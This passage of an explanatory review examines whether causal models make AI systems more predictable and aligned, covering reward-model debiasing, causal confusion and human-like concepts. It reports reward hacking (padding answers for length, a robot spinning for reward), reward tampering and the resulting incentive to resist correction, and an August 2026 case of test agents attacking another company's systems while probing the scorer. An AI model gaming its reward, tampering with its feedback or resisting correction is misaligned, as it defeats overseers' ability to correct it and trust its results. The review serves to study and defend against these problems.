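On their slides, Bellot and colleagues describe these bounds as the limit for a purely data-driven approach that assumes only that the system is competent, and add that a causal diagram could improve them. The barometer example provides the strongest argument that causal structure makes systems more predictable. Once the observer knows the arrows in each program's causal model, and that no hidden cause interferes with them, the range from −0.92 to 0.68 shrinks to a single number, −0.6 for the first program and 0.2 for the second.

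But the observer needs to know the causal model that the program itself uses, which may be wrong. A meteorologist who assumed that both programs understood barometers would forecast that both would sail, and would be wrong about the first. Engineers might know a program's model because they installed it and checked that it was a causal abstraction of the program. They might also infer the model from behaviour, but only if they see how the agent responds to changes such as a moved needle. The forecast then partly repeats the results of tests that someone has already run.

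Even a complete causal model leaves several things open:

- **The goal.** If the second program's owners valued staying in port at 0.9, it would stay. With no information about how the agent's real goal relates to the observed score, the bounds again allow everything.
- **Errors.** An agent that can't reliably distinguish scores less than 0.25 apart might choose either option, since sailing is ahead by only 0.2. For such agents, the advantage must exceed a threshold λ, not just zero.
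- **Ties.** If staying scored exactly 0.8, the causal model would give the second program no reason to prefer either decision. A language model usually has many equally good ways to word an answer, so an observer might forecast the content but not the wording.

### Concepts that are present but not in use

Inspecting a network's activations may not reveal what it will do, because networks can hold information that has no effect on their answers, as the earlier experiment with names and pronouns showed. A probe might find falling pressure in the boat program's activations even if the program doesn't rely on pressure.

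Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied what determines the effect. They represent a concept such as "green" by a direction in the network's activations, and measure how much a small push in that direction raises the probability of words that express the concept. To a first approximation, the effect is the product of three factors:

$$\text{effect} \approx \text{capacity} \times \text{responsiveness} \times \text{alignment}$$

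Capacity is how strongly the push changes the output at all. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's words can gain probability in this context. If their total probability is q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.1 when q is 1%. Alignment here is a correlation that shows whether the push favours the concept's words over others, and is unrelated to what designers or users intend.

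Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, pushing a model towards a concept could make the concept's words less likely.

One example used the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final position had the highest capacity, but its alignment with the direction for "green" was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at the word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the probability that the model would answer "green" as pushing at the final position.

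These effects depend heavily on context. The direction that best promoted a concept in one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers. So an observer who has correctly labelled a direction "green" still can't assume it will have the same effect in the next passage.

Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions, excluding directions that predicted the concept but had little effect on the output. Steering means pushing activations to change what the model writes. Compared with ordinary probes, the new probes improved median steering performance by 29%, with improvements of 17% to 118% across the four models, while the accuracy of detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But they often did about as well as a simple existing method, which takes the difference between average activations with and without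 the concept.

A system can become easier to steer without becoming easier to forecast. The closest result to a forecast is that capacity, calculated from the network in advance, closely matched how much interventions then changed the output. This calculation needs full access to the network and must be repeated for every passage, so it would help an auditor who can run it much more than a user.

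### Forecasts with and without an explanation

The link between causal structure and predictability is the least tested of those examined so far. Few experiments have compared forecasts made with and without a causal explanation, and in none of the studies below did people forecast the behavior of both a network with built-in causal structure and an ordinary one.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) came closest to testing this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. They showed 120 people clips of an AI agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II and gave each quarter of the group a different kind of explanation. The causal explanations traced how an action leads to the agent's goals, such as building supply depots in order to destroy more enemy units. Each person then predicted the agent's next action eight times, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I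 don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, simpler | 10.90 |

People without explanations scored barely above 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. People scored higher with the simpler causal explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with the explanation that named one variable (p = 0.034). The detailed version wasn't significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097).

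This is evidence that causal explanations can help people forecast, but it doesn't show that causal structure inside a network does. Madumal and colleagues drew the causal graph by hand and fitted its equations alongside an ordinary agent. They also simplified the game to four actions and nine variables. In tests without people, the fitted model predicted the agent's actions about 95% of the time in StarCraft, but about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot.

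A correct explanation doesn't help everyone. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs. Highlighting showed which part of each graph the AI had used, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% accuracy. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but only some did well even with perfect highlighting. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, so accurate prediction doesn't prove correct causal understanding.

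Language models can also explain their own answers, and Hong and Roth tested whether those explanations help predict a model's other answers. They gave people and AI judges a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Do all birds fly?", and asked them to predict its answer to a variation, such as "Do some birds fly?". Both groups predicted better when they saw the model's explanation. The average gain was about 0.31 for a weaker AI judge and 0.15 for a stronger one, which needed less help.

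Some of that gain may come from judges becoming more willing to answer. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored 0.405 without explanations, which is worse than guessing, probably because it could decline to answer. The explanations were the model's own accounts of its reasoning, and nobody had checked that they identified real causes.

### Can knowledge of a network's internals improve forecasts?

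The best evidence in favour comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They forecast whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer correctly when the prompts changed. In one task, the model had to decide whether a price lay between two others, and earlier research had found where in the network it makes those comparisons.

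The method uses interchange interventions, which take the value of a key causal variable from the model's run on the new prompt and insert it into its runs on old prompts that it answered correctly. If the answers change as the causal model implies, the model is probably solving the new problem in its usual way, so the method forecasts a correct answer.

On ordinary price questions, the causal method had an AUC of 0.907, while a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the end of the prompt had 0.955. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, not far above guessing, while the causal method's fell only to 0.856. Across ten such changes in five tasks, the causal method did best on eight, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller (0.81 against 0.77) on multiple-choice exam questions with a distracting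 passage, a task whose mechanism researchers know much less about.

The method can only run after the model has answered the new prompt, and it predicts whether that answer is right. It could therefore help a user decide when to trust a model, but it could not warn anyone about an unexpected action.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter test on behaviour that nobody had planted or explained beforehand. An AI investigator found odd responses and edited the prompts to see what changed them. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to judge whether a given edit would change a behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15.

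Opus received either the conversation alone or the conversation plus one of three tools for reading the model's activations. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third splits them into labelled features. None of the tools improved Opus's forecasts for either of the two models tested, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as forecasters.

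This is strong evidence against those tools but much weaker evidence against causal explanations, because the tools hardly ever gave any. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that describes activations in words explicitly described one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the forecaster from intervening on the network, because intervening would come close to running the experiment the forecaster was supposed to predict. Huang and colleagues had a known mechanism and could intervene, which may explain why they succeeded.

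Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of these experiments. This made the models much better at forecasting how edits would change their own behaviour, and about as good as Opus. But in a separate test, a different model trained on the same data forecast just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write open-ended explanations. These helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and those claims were often wrong.

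## Can causal knowledge help a system learn what people want?

A planner that learned its objective from the hospital's family ratings might mistake a correlate of approval for a cause and move patients to the highly rated east wing instead of treating them. Whether causal structure helps with alignment depends partly on whether causal methods can prevent this mistake.

### Imitating the wrong thing

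Systems that learn by imitation can make the same mistake, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, and the images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The rule "brake if the light is on" fits the recordings well, because braking usually lasts for many frames. But on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network following this rule never starts braking. If engineers mask the dashboard, the network has to rely on cues such as pedestrians, and it drives well.

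The extra information improves accuracy on the recordings but makes the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game that compared a network given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The first network predicted the recorded actions better, but it drove about half as far and averaged almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38, though both figures varied widely). *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake-light example as a case of a hidden common cause, because a hazard on the road leads to both the braking and the light.

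With n input features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any of these sets, then experiment to find the right one. They either ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidate sets lead to the most different actions, or let the network drive with different sets and record its score. The first method needed far fewer questions to the expert than a standard method of correcting imitators. The second requires a score that already measures good driving, and engineers often have no such score for what people want.

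### Rewards learned from preferences

One way to get a score is to learn it from comparisons. People say which of two behaviours they prefer, and engineers train a reward model r to give the preferred one a higher score. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Engineers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a system to get high scores.

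In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this procedure on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known "true" reward, so they could check what the robots had learned.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
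|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing robots received higher learned rewards than the successful ones (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task), so the problem was the learned rewards, not the reinforcement learning. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, and spinning was far faster than any movement in that data. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, the robot did much better.

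Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller value of "spoon position minus mouth position" meant a better result. This value is zero at the mouth and negative behind it. The learned reward kept rising as the value fell below zero, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. A correct list of causes would not have fixed this, because the spoon's position is a cause of the true reward. The reward model had learned the wrong relationship between the two.

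Leaving a cause out of the reward model's input did even more damage. When the reward model had no information about the food on the spoon, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had that information. Errors in the preference labels also made the robots perform worse, even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. In some cases, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

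### Why longer answers win

Companies train language models in a similar way. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that score well. Suppose the reward model has learned

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{length}$$

An answer with quality 2 and length 1 scores 2.5, while an answer with quality 1.5 and length 3 scores 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model gives the better answer a 38% chance of being preferred, whereas on quality alone it would be 62%. An assistant can gain as much reward from two more units of length as from one more unit of quality, and length is usually easier to add. Padding answers to gain reward is a form of reward hacking.

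The 0.5 could have two sources. Raters may care only about quality, but careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and better. The reward model would then use length because it is easier to detect than quality. Alternatively, length itself may impress the raters, in which case it does cause approval and an accurate causal model of the raters would include it.

### Penalising dependence on chosen features

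Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, begin with a list of features that shouldn't affect the score, such as length. Ideally, changing only an answer's length would leave its score the same. Testing this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, and these are hard to write. Wang and colleagues use a weaker condition, which is that short and long answers should have the same distribution of scores. They sort answers into bins by length and minimise

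$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

The first part is the ordinary loss for a prompt x with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. In the second part, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin m, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are.

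Equal score distributions don't guarantee that length has no effect, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The method can also penalize a good reward model. Suppose careful writers produce long answers with an average quality of 2, and careless writers produce short ones with an average quality of 1. A model whose scores equal quality ignores length, but it is still penalized because its average score differs between the length bins. Subtracting one point from every long answer would make the averages equal but introduce a bias against length. A "conditional" version of the method can reduce this problem by comparing preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

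Wang and colleagues also tested assistants trained with these reward models, building both from Llama-3 8B. To test for sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a small training set. With an ordinary reward model, the trained assistant used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of the test prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the basic method and 19.8% with the conditional version. But the prompt template has the user suggest the correct answer, so agreeing was accurate. The test therefore shows that the method can suppress a planted phrase, but not that it makes an assistant contradict users who are wrong.

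In another test, the assistant had to classify reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which a topic, such as food, was associated with positive reviews. The table averages the results over three topics per dataset. Bias is the size of the topic's effect on the predictions, so zero is best. Accuracy covers only reviews that mention the topic.

| Dataset | Ordinary: bias, accuracy | Basic method: bias, accuracy | Conditional: bias, accuracy |
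|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9, 70% | 3.8, 98% | 0.6, 99% |
| IMDB | 18.2, 74% | 11.7, 88% | 6.2, 58% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9, 67% | 2.3, 65% | 1.8, 82% |

Bias fell in every dataset, but accuracy didn't always rise. On IMDB, the conditional version was the least biased and the least accurate. In a separate test of discrimination by race, gender and age, the basic method reduced the average effect of these attributes on the assistant's decisions from 0.121 to 0.058, with little change in the general quality of its answers. The evidence that the method improves trained assistants is therefore fairly good, but only for biases the researchers had listed.

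### Training on rewritten answers

Instead of listing what doesn't matter, engineers can list what does. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes these as two kinds of causal remedy, one that weakens the influence of irrelevant features and one that strengthens the influence of relevant ones. As an example of strengthening, it gives CROME, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. CROME works as follows:

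1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the attributes that determine quality, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as preferred.
3. Other training pairs combine two existing answers with an unrelated question. Neither answers the question, so the pair counts as a tie.
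4. The new reward model trains on the original data plus the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Suppose two answers about baking bread, one long and one short, appear under a question about tax. With λ = 1, the pair adds 0.69 to the loss if their scores are equal and 1.13 if the long answer scores two points higher. The tie therefore discourages the model from rewarding length, without anyone having to identify length as a problem.

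The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. All the models in the table compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs but doesn't target particular attributes.

| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
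| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

For the largest model, CROME improved most over RRM in safety (87.1% against 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% against 87.3%). For Qwen, CROME did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (61.7% against 64.8%).

Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters the wording of RewardBench items without changing their meaning. With the largest model, CROME did better than the alternatives on 21 of the 23 alterations. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, not much less than RRM's 21.5%. Most of CROME's lead on the altered items therefore came from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

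In the ablations, reward models trained without ties did worst on both benchmarks. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties in which the language model rewrites a rejected answer to match the preferred one in quality while keeping its original style.

A theorem in the paper suggests why CROME might handle many irrelevant features at once. Under idealised conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. One condition is that quality attributes don't affect irrelevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues say elsewhere that quality attributes can do this, for example when a clearer answer is also a different length. The theorem therefore doesn't cover one of the main difficulties that the ties address.

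Srivastava and colleagues had an existing model write several answers to each prompt, then used a reward model to pick one. When there were 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 21.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. This is evidence that CROME selects better answers. The researchers did not use its scores to train an assistant with reinforcement learning, which is a harder test because it can push an assistant towards kinds of answer that the original model would almost never write, as it did with the spinning robot.

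### Separating relevant from irrelevant features

Nobody can list every feature that an assistant might exploit, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. In their method, CausalRM, the network has to find the division itself. An encoder converts the language model's internal summary of an answer into 128 "causal" numbers, $z_c$, and 512 "non-causal" numbers, $z_n$. Training combines four elements:

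- The reward comes from $z_c$ alone and has to predict the raters' choices.
- An adversary tries to predict those choices from $z_n$, while the encoder learns to make it fail.
- A decoder reconstructs the original summary from $z_c$ and $z_n$ together, so that the two parts don't lose too much information.
- Two penalties limit how much information each part carries.

The encoder minimises

$$L_{pref} + \lambda_1 KL_c + \lambda_2 KL_n + \lambda_3 L_{rec} - \lambda_4 L_{adv}$$

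where the terms are the preference loss, the two information penalties, the reconstruction error and the adversary's error.

This objective separates features that predict approval from features that don't, which is different from separating causes from correlates. If longer answers usually win in the training data, length helps predict the raters' choices. The adversary could then exploit any trace of length in $z_n$, so training tends to push the encoder to remove length from the "non-causal" part and keep it in the "causal" one. Yang and colleagues prove that their approach can recover the relevant features under certain conditions, including some on invariance and variability. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) also claims theoretical guarantees for a method that first isolates features free of bias and then trains the reward model on those alone.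 As with invariance across environments, it is hard to know whether real data meet such conditions.

The experiments were more encouraging than we would expect from this objection. Yang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and trained assistants by reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in mathematics, first on familiar kinds of problem and then on new ones. GoalRM, another recent method, does not separate causal from non-causal features.

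| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Trained assistant's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9%, 83.0% | 67.8%, 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3%, 82.2% | 72.5%, 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1%, 85.6% | 74.0%, 89.6% |

The assistant trained with CausalRM improved at mathematics, where answers can be checked without relying on another model's judgement. But training with GoalRM produced about three-quarters of that gain on familiar problems and over 80% of it on new ones. In open-ended dialogue on new kinds of prompt, an AI judge rated the CausalRM assistant better than one trained with an ordinary reward model 51% of the time and worse 16% of the time. Against the GoalRM assistant, it was rated better 32% of the time and worse 18% of the time, with ties in the rest.

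Yang and colleagues also planted a phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. A model that picked the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would have been right about 80% of the time in training. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy on familiar prompts by 11.4 points, but lowered CausalRM's by only 1.7.

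The information penalties seem to be part of why CausalRM didn't use such a useful clue, though the objective alone doesn't explain it. Accuracy in this test was 70.6% with the penalties and 46.0% without them. In mathematics, removing any single element of the method eliminated most or all of its advantage over the ordinary reward model.

### Who decides what counts as quality?

The methods take their distinction between quality and irrelevant features from different sources. Wang and colleagues let people choose the irrelevant features, and explain in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true. CROME relies on a language model's list of quality attributes. CausalRM relies on the raters' choices, including any biases in them.

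Experiments on raters can't settle what people want. Suppose researchers show raters the same answer with and without a compliment to the reader, and find that the compliment causes higher approval. Whether the assistant should flatter people depends on what they want on reflection, which a causal model of their ratings doesn't show. Whether a feature should count can also depend on context. For example, length is part of the quality of a detailed tutorial but is padding in a reply to a yes-or-no question.

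A language model can supply the missing judgement, but the result then depends on how good that judgement is. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, CROME still beat RRM on RewardBench. They suggest that CROME's strength may therefore come from the causal method and not just from what the labelling model knows. But CROME's lead fell from 5.3 points to 2.6, so about half of it depended on which model did the labelling.

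The labelling model may also have its own biases. If it treats a confident tone as a sign of factuality, its "more factual" rewrites will sound more confident, and the reward model will learn to reward confidence. Tests that use another language model as the judge could miss this if the judge has the same bias. Mathematics problems and human checks of factual claims are better tests because they don't rely on a model's impression of the answer.

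The best evidence about biases that nobody listed in advance comes from reWordBench, because CROME's training didn't target the benchmark's alterations. However, these are mostly surface changes such as paraphrases and irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues argue that engineers can't anticipate every bias, but they test invariance only to length and a planted phrase, both chosen in advance. Srivastava and colleagues say it's an open question whether CROME would work on entirely new kinds of spurious correlation.

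### When an agent understands how its reward is produced

Better causal knowledge could also make matters worse, because an agent trained to maximise reward could use it to interfere with the process that produces the reward. An accurate causal model of the world includes the parts of that process, such as the raters, the program that turns their ratings into a score, and the computer that runs the program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent would have a reason to interfere.

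Their main example is an agent that pushes objects around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. To study its incentives, they use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Dotted arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides. A simplified diagram for one decision has two paths:

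$$A \rightarrow S \rightarrow R \qquad\qquad A \rightarrow \Theta \rightarrow R$$

A stands for the agent's decision, S for the positions of the objects, Θ for the settings of the program that calculates the reward, and R for the reward the agent receives.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision to the reward through the variable the agent would influence. S is on such a path, as the designers intended, but so is Θ. If the agent had no way to affect the program, there would be no arrow from A to Θ, and the designers could rule out this incentive. A path doesn't prove that there is an incentive, because an arrow means only that one variable can affect another.

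Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it rewrites the program that computes its reward or manipulates the feedback used to train that program. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. An agent tampers with the inputs if it gives the program false information, for instance by covering a camera with a picture of diamonds.

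One way to stop an agent from tampering with its reward function is to have it judge its plans by the function it has now. Suppose it could either bring one diamond to the goal area, or rewrite the function to give a point for each rock and then bring three rocks. An agent that maximises future reward would choose the rocks, because they would earn 3 points and the diamond only 1. The current function scores the three rocks at −3 and the diamond at 1, so an agent that judges its plans by that function has no reason to rewrite it.

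The same rule can give the agent a reason to resist correction. If people want to correct a faulty reward function, the agent may expect its actions after the change to score lower under the present function. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such updates as a form of tampering. Other proposals therefore have the agent learn the intended reward function, often from feedback about hypothetical situations rather than those its actions have produced. To address tampering with inputs, one proposal bases the reward on the agent's model of the environment rather than directly on its sensors. The agent then gains nothing by covering the camera if it knows that the diamonds haven't moved.

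The path and the objective create the incentive, and causal knowledge helps the agent find and use the path. Keeping agents ignorant of causes would be an unreliable safeguard, because an agent might discover how to tamper without advanced causal reasoning, as Everitt and colleagues note. Better reward models don't remove the incentive either. CROME and the other methods change how the score depends on an answer, but an assistant might still influence the people who give the ratings. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something similar by affecting users' emotions to get more "likes".

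Causal influence diagrams are most useful to the designers, who can check for unwanted paths before they build the agent. But the check is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. If the designers wrongly believe the program is secure and so leave out the arrow from A to Θ, they will rule out an incentive that the agent has.

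## Is human-like reasoning needed, or enough, for good values?

An agent that understands exactly how its reward comes about can use that knowledge to tamper with the reward. Some researchers hope that another property, human-like reasoning, would make it easier for an AI to value what people value. Human-like reasoning uses people's concepts and patterns of inference, including their typical errors. A system can have this property without being able to reason causally, or the reverse.

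Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give two causal explanations of a broken vase. In the first, the impact turns kinetic energy into stress, the stress exceeds what the material can bear, and cracks spread through a network of molecules. In the second, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. A simulator based on the first explanation might predict every crack without any concept of a cat or a vase. By contrast, a man who wears the same socks to every match because his team once won while he had them on is reasoning in a very human way, but he is wrong about the causes.

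Lange and Kording argue that the second kind of story suits agents with limited time, memory and attention, who need models that are good enough to act on. People also sort objects into types, so someone who knows what happens to a dropped cup can guess what will happen to a dropped bowl. Causal models with a fixed set of variables handle such analogies awkwardly.

### The case for shared concepts

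*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known general argument for human-like machines. It argues that machines should have causal models, intuitive theories of objects and of other minds, and the ability to build new concepts from old ones. One of its examples is the video game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network was trained on about 924 hours of play, while the people it was compared with had about two hours.

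That argument is mostly about learning quickly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes the argument about values, pointing out that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) concludes that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. For example, a system can follow the instruction "don't hurt anyone" as intended only if it applies "hurt" to roughly the same cases as the person who gave the instruction.

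Suppose a woman tells a kitchen robot that she avoids meat. She doesn't count fish as meat, but the robot does. It offers her ten fish dishes and ten beef dishes, and she eats five of the fish dishes and refuses all the beef. The robot calculates that she accepted "meat" 5 times out of 20, so it concludes that her objection is mild and keeps serving beef.

The 2023 paper analyses this kind of error in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers people's goals from their behaviour, and proposes that the system reason about concepts and values together. The robot could compare two explanations. If the woman accepted a quarter of everything the robot calls meat, the chance of this exact pattern would be about 0.3%. If she never ate beef and accepted half of the fish, the chance would be about 25%. The second explanation makes the evidence 75 times as likely, so the robot has strong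 reason to revise its idea of what she means by "meat".

Lange and Kording add that people designed much of their environment for other people. Door handles and road signs make sense to someone with ordinary human expectations, so those expectations are useful to a machine too.

### Does a human sense of similarity help a machine learn values?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested part of this idea. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Two hundred people judged how similar the actions were. Another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and popularity, with 20 people per scale.

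Wynn and colleagues then obtained similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models. They measured how human-like each model was by correlating its scores with people's. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest.

A simple learning agent then used one model's similarity scores, which it couldn't change. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received the human rating, plus some noise, as its reward. Only 25 of the 50 actions were available in this phase. Afterwards, the agent chose among the other 25 without further learning.

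To predict the rating of a new action, the paper's theory uses

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where y holds the ratings of the known actions, K their similarities to one another, and K\* their similarities to the new action. Suppose the agent knows two unrelated actions, stealing a quarter (40 points below neutral) and buying a coffee (20 above). The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its similarity to the theft is 0.8 and to the coffee 0.1, the prediction is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.1 × 20 = −30, so the agent avoids it. If the agent judged similarity by the length of the descriptions, the taxi would resemble the coffee more than the theft. With the two similarities reversed, the prediction would be +12.

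The table shows how a model's human-likeness correlated with the agent's performance on new actions for six of the ten scales. A "bad" action is one rated below 50.

| Scale | Correlation with average rating | Correlation with number of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.22 |
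| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Agents with more human-like similarity scores did better on nine of the ten scales. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty was the exception because it varies so much from person to person. In the learning phase, more human-like agents also got higher average ratings, but on four scales, including morality, they took slightly more bad actions. The extra bad actions were rated just below 50, while severely bad actions became rarer.

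The correlations alone don't show that human-likeness caused the improvement, because the more human-like models may be better models in general. Two further tests help with this. When Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each model's scores towards the human ones, every model's performance improved. They also compared the human scores with scores based only on the length of the descriptions. On new actions, the agent with the human scores chose actions with an average morality of 71 and took about 18 bad ones, compared with an average of 52 and 438 bad actions for the agent with the length-based scores.

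This is good evidence that a human sense of similarity helps a machine generalise from a few human judgements. But it covers only 50 short descriptions rated by English-speaking internet users in the United States. The agent also had to learn only average ratings, which are much simpler than anyone's actual values.

### Why understanding people isn't enough

The same formula shows why human-like similarity can't guarantee good behaviour. Predictions are proportional to the ratings, so reversing the sign of every rating reverses the sign of every prediction. The prediction for refusing to pay the taxi driver becomes +30, and the agent then refuses to pay because it correctly classes this as similar to theft. Even in the actual experiment, human-like scores helped the agent pursue popularity and social status, which can conflict with morality.

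Human-like reasoning isn't enough for good values, as humans themselves show. Most people who commit fraud reason normally, and a successful con artist needs an excellent grasp of trust, promises and what the victim believes. Lake and colleagues give a harmless example of how the same understanding can serve different goals. Someone who understands the video game Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to die as quickly as possible, without learning the game again.

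The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

The mathematics of decisions also keeps the two apart. If P is a causal model and U assigns a value to each outcome y, the best action is

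$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_y P(y \mid do(a))\, U(y)$$

A causal model does not determine the goal a planner uses it for. An accurate one is enough to find effective policies for any goal that depends on the modelled variables, so the hospital's model would work equally well for a planner that wants patients to die and one that wants them to live.

In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents which had attacked another company's systems during a test seemed to be motivated mainly by working out how the test's scorer operated. The agents investigated skilfully, but in pursuit of a goal nobody wanted.

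Defenders of human-like reasoning can accept all of this. Wynn and colleagues themselves call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient, and a commenter on Hobbhahn and Seiler's post calls causal reasoning necessary but not sufficient. Even someone with good intentions can't reliably be kind if they can't tell kindness from flattery.

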